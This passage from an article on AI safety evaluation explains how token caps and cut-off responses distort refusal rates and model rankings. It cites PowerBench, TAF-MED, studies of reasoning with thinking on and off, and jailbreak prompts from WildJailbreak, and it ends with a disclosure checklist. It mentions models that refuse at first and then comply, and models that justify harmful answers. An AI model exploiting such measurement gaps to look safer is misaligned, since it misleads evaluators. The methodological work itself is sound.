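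Mazeika and colleagues checked their judges on unusual replies, including ones that begin with a refusal and then comply. Evaluators should add cut-off replies to this kind of check, because a random sample is unlikely to contain any when cut-offs are rare. At the 0.14% cut-off rate that Martorell and colleagues recorded for English, a random sample of 60 replies would have less than a 10% chance of containing one.

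### Refusals among cut-off responses

PowerBench has some of the best published detail on cut-offs in a safety test. Martorell and colleagues sent 768 requests in eight languages to 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones. They also varied the nationalities of the people involved and whether the user was a person or an AI agent. Reasoning was off, and they capped responses at 5,000 tokens to stop repetition loops. Only 2,194 of the 495,936 responses (0.44%) reached the cap.

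The cut-off responses differed from the rest, though not always in the same direction. For requests that would shift power, the judge recorded these refusal rates:

| Language | Cut-off responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 14% |
| Swahili | 56% | 17% |
| Chinese | 10% | 14% |

The English figure comes from 17 responses, 10 of which the judge called refusals, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 82%. Even the lower end is well above 14%. The rate is probably high because many of these responses were loops, which the judge's instructions would class as refusals. The Chinese responses may have included more useful answers that ran long, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

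These differences have almost no effect on the English results. Only 25 of the 18,432 English responses to the basic requests were cut off. Each model gave 768 responses, so even if all 25 came from one model, they could move its refusal rate by at most 3.3 points. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, so most of the ranking would hold, although neighbouring models could in principle change places.

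In Swahili, by contrast, the cap cut off 5.4% of responses, mostly from two models. It cut off 85% of responses from Amazon's nova-2-lite and 25% from Nvidia's nemotron-3.5-lightning. A Swahili refusal rate for nova-2-lite would mainly measure how the judge scores looping responses. Martorell and colleagues excluded both models from their comparison of languages, which reduced the Swahili cut-off rate to 0.9%.

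They describe the overall effect of truncation as minimal because it affected so few responses. That is fair for the whole study but less so for individual languages. With all 24 models included, dropping the cut-off responses lowers the Swahili refusal rate for attempts to take power from someone else from 26.6% to 25.4%. Average refusal rates for these requests differ by only about five points across the eight languages, so a 1.2-point shift is a noticeable part of the range. Excluding the two worst-affected models was a better safeguard than relying on the low overall truncation rate.

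Another 2,879 responses stopped early because of a provider error or a content filter, more than the number that hit the cap. The judge scored the incomplete text. A filter often stops a reply because of what it contains, so these responses can't be missing at random. Someone choosing a service may want to count a filtered reply as safe, because users never see the rest, but researchers studying the model itself should count it separately.

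### Rankings that changed

The token cap hardly affected the results of TAF-MED, a safety test. Jamil and Schmitt ran 500 three-turn conversations with each of eight models and allowed 2,000 tokens per reply. Only four of the 12,000 replies reached the limit, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini gave unsafe guidance at some point in 97.2% of its conversations. That figure stayed at 97.2% when Jamil and Schmitt dropped the four replies, and rose to 97.4% when they dropped the four conversations containing them.

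Gemini ranked last either way. The next-worst model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave unsafe guidance in 90.6% of 500 conversations, 33 fewer than Gemini, so four conversations could not have closed the gap.

The limit on the number of turns mattered much more. If the test had stopped after the first reply, Gemini would have looked far safer than Llama, with unsafe replies in 25.8% of conversations against 55.0%. Over three turns of the same conversations, Llama looks safer. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so the reversal is real. A one-turn test cannot detect a model that refuses at first and complies when the user asks again.

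An earlier round of the same study suggests that technical settings can change a safety ranking too. In that round, the models ran with different decoding settings and output limits. Jamil and Schmitt then repeated the test with harmonised settings and published the change in each rate. Subtracting the changes gives the earlier results for the seven models that took part in both rounds:

| Model | First reply unsafe, earlier | First reply unsafe, harmonised | Any reply unsafe, earlier | Any reply unsafe, harmonised |
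|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 27.0% | 14.8% | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.0% | 20.0% | 58.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.6% | 20.4% | 89.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 23.6% | 24.8% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.6% | 25.8% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.4% | 55.0% | 89.2% | 90.6% |

Between the two rounds, Grok rose from sixth place to first on first replies, and Gemini fell from second to sixth. Grok was 8.4 points worse than Gemini in the earlier round and 11.0 points better in the later one. If the earlier round also used all 500 scenarios, both differences are statistically significant. Grok also overtook Claude Sonnet, but their first-reply rates in the later round are too close to rank the two reliably.

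The output limits may not have caused the reversal, because the decoding settings changed at the same time. A tight limit was most likely to cut off Gemini's replies, which were by far the longest, with a median of 577 words. Grok's were the shortest, at 149 words, so a limit is less likely to explain its improvement. Repeating the test with only the limit changed would show whether it caused the reversal.

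Changing the scoring rule can also reverse which of two models looks safer. Nguyen and colleagues placed harmful requests inside a fictional story and sent them to Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded more often on Vicuna (78% against 72%) when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but more often on Qwen3 (50% against 32%) when scored by a judge that looked for specific and convincing answers. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so the first difference is only three requests, and the second also falls just short of significance. The results are therefore weak evidence about which model is safer.

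None of these cases isolates the effect of a token cap on a safety ranking. The car-wash experiment described earlier comes closer, because a higher cap removed the apparent advantage of thinking.

### Thinking on and thinking off

To test whether reasoning makes a model safer, many studies compare its responses with thinking on and off. Truncation is especially likely to bias this comparison, because the same output limit may cut off many responses with thinking on but almost none with it off.

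Martorell and colleagues handled truncation well in a smaller experiment with eight models. They raised the cap from 5,000 to 20,000 tokens when reasoning was on and reported how many responses they excluded. The models refused less often when they reasoned. At the higher of two effort levels, the odds of a refusal were about a fifth of those with reasoning off. The effect ranged from a fall of 41 points for Grok 4.3, on requests to take power from others, to almost no change for three other models.

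Missing responses can't explain this result. The study excluded 31 responses for containing no reasoning or no answer. Of these, 29 came from glm-5.2, or 1.9% of its responses with reasoning on. Even if all 29 had been refusals, the model's refusal rate would have risen by less than two points. A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean a model is less safe, because many of the requests were legitimate.

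In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured both sides of that trade-off. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, and sampled 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off. Thinking changed the majority verdict for at most 30% of the requests in any group. With thinking on, three of the models, including Qwen3-8B, complied more often with both kinds of request and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often, so no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

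Cut-offs could in principle produce the pattern in the first three models. Ri and colleagues judged only the final answer, counting it as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers agreed and as compliance otherwise. If a cut-off left the answer empty, it would therefore count as compliance unless the classifiers called it a refusal. This would make the thinking mode look more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests.

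But the majority vote gives a good deal of protection. If a model would refuse a request every time, at least 16 of the 32 responses would have to be cut off to change the verdict. A cut-off rate of a few per cent would rarely do that unless the cut-offs were concentrated on particular requests, as repetition loops sometimes are. Ri and colleagues leave some details of the evaluation to an appendix. To judge the effect of truncation, a reader would need the cap and the cut-off rate in each mode, and ideally the number of requests that lost half their responses.

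The same study suggests that evaluators could handle cut-off traces by forcing an answer. Ri and colleagues stopped traces after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their natural length and had the model answer from what it had written. The decision to refuse or comply rarely changed after the first 20%. Forcing an answer may therefore work better for refusals than for hard maths problems, where the missing part of the trace can contain the solution. Evaluators should first test the method on long responses that did finish, because the decision may be less settled than average in responses that hit the cap.

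Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, examined reasoning traces using 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests written to get past safeguards. A classifier called Llama-Guard judged the final responses. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model identified the risk early in its trace but then produced a justification for answering. If a cap stops the trace between those two points, the model never gives the harmful answer, and a classifier would probably label the empty response safe.

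In one set of tests of the original Qwen3 models, the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was 38.8% for the 8B model, 34.0% for the 14B and 35.2% for the 32B. If these rates counted cut-off responses as safe, a 5% cut-off rate in the 14B model alone would be enough to make it unclear whether the 14B or the 8B model was safer. Gaps of this size are inconclusive when a study doesn't report cut-off rates for the models or modes it compares.

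Mao and colleagues also compared ways of training models to be safer, and here the gaps are much larger. Their own method reduced the 14B model's unsafe rate from 34.0% to 2.8% and left its MATH-500 score almost unchanged, so the model is unlikely to have stopped finishing its traces. The results for a rival method, SafePath, are harder to interpret. It lowered the 32B model's unsafe rate from 35.2% to 22.8%, but the model's MATH-500 score also fell from 97.6% to 60.4%. Fine-tuning can leave a model's traces unfinished, so part of the apparent gain in safety could come from missing answers. Counting the responses with no final answer would test this.

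Li and colleagues reached a more favourable view of reasoning. They ranked 32 open models on five safety tests, and the three safest, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, were all reasoning models. They did well even though the scoring rule also penalised harmful text in the reasoning trace. But the reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were among the least safe, and the ranking compares models that come from different developers and were trained differently. It is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of thinking than a test of one model with thinking on and off.

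### What a safety report should disclose

A reader can check whether cut-offs affect a safety comparison if the report gives the following:

- The token cap, time limit and turn limit for each model and mode, and whether the reasoning trace counts towards the cap.
- The number of finished harmful replies, finished refusals and cut-off responses, with separate counts for harmful and harmless requests and for each language.
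- The number of replies that were empty, looped, or stopped because of a content filter or a provider error.
- The exact rule for scoring each of these, and whether the judge reads the trace, the answer or both.
- The judge's verdicts on cut-off responses compared with finished ones, and its agreement with people on a sample that deliberately includes cut-off responses.
- The judge's own token cap and the number of verdicts it failed to return. A judge that reasons can run out of tokens too.
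- The number of attempts at each request and how they combine into one result. If one harmful reply is enough to fail a request, every retry gives the model another chance to fail.
- The rate of harmful replies with cut-off responses counted first as safe and then as harmful, and whether the order of the models is the same in both cases.

For Model A in the invented example, the main entry would be "120 harmful replies, 665 refusals and 215 cut-off responses; harmful rate between 12.0% and 33.5%". Model B's rate of 20.0% falls within that range, so a reader could not conclude that Model A is safer.
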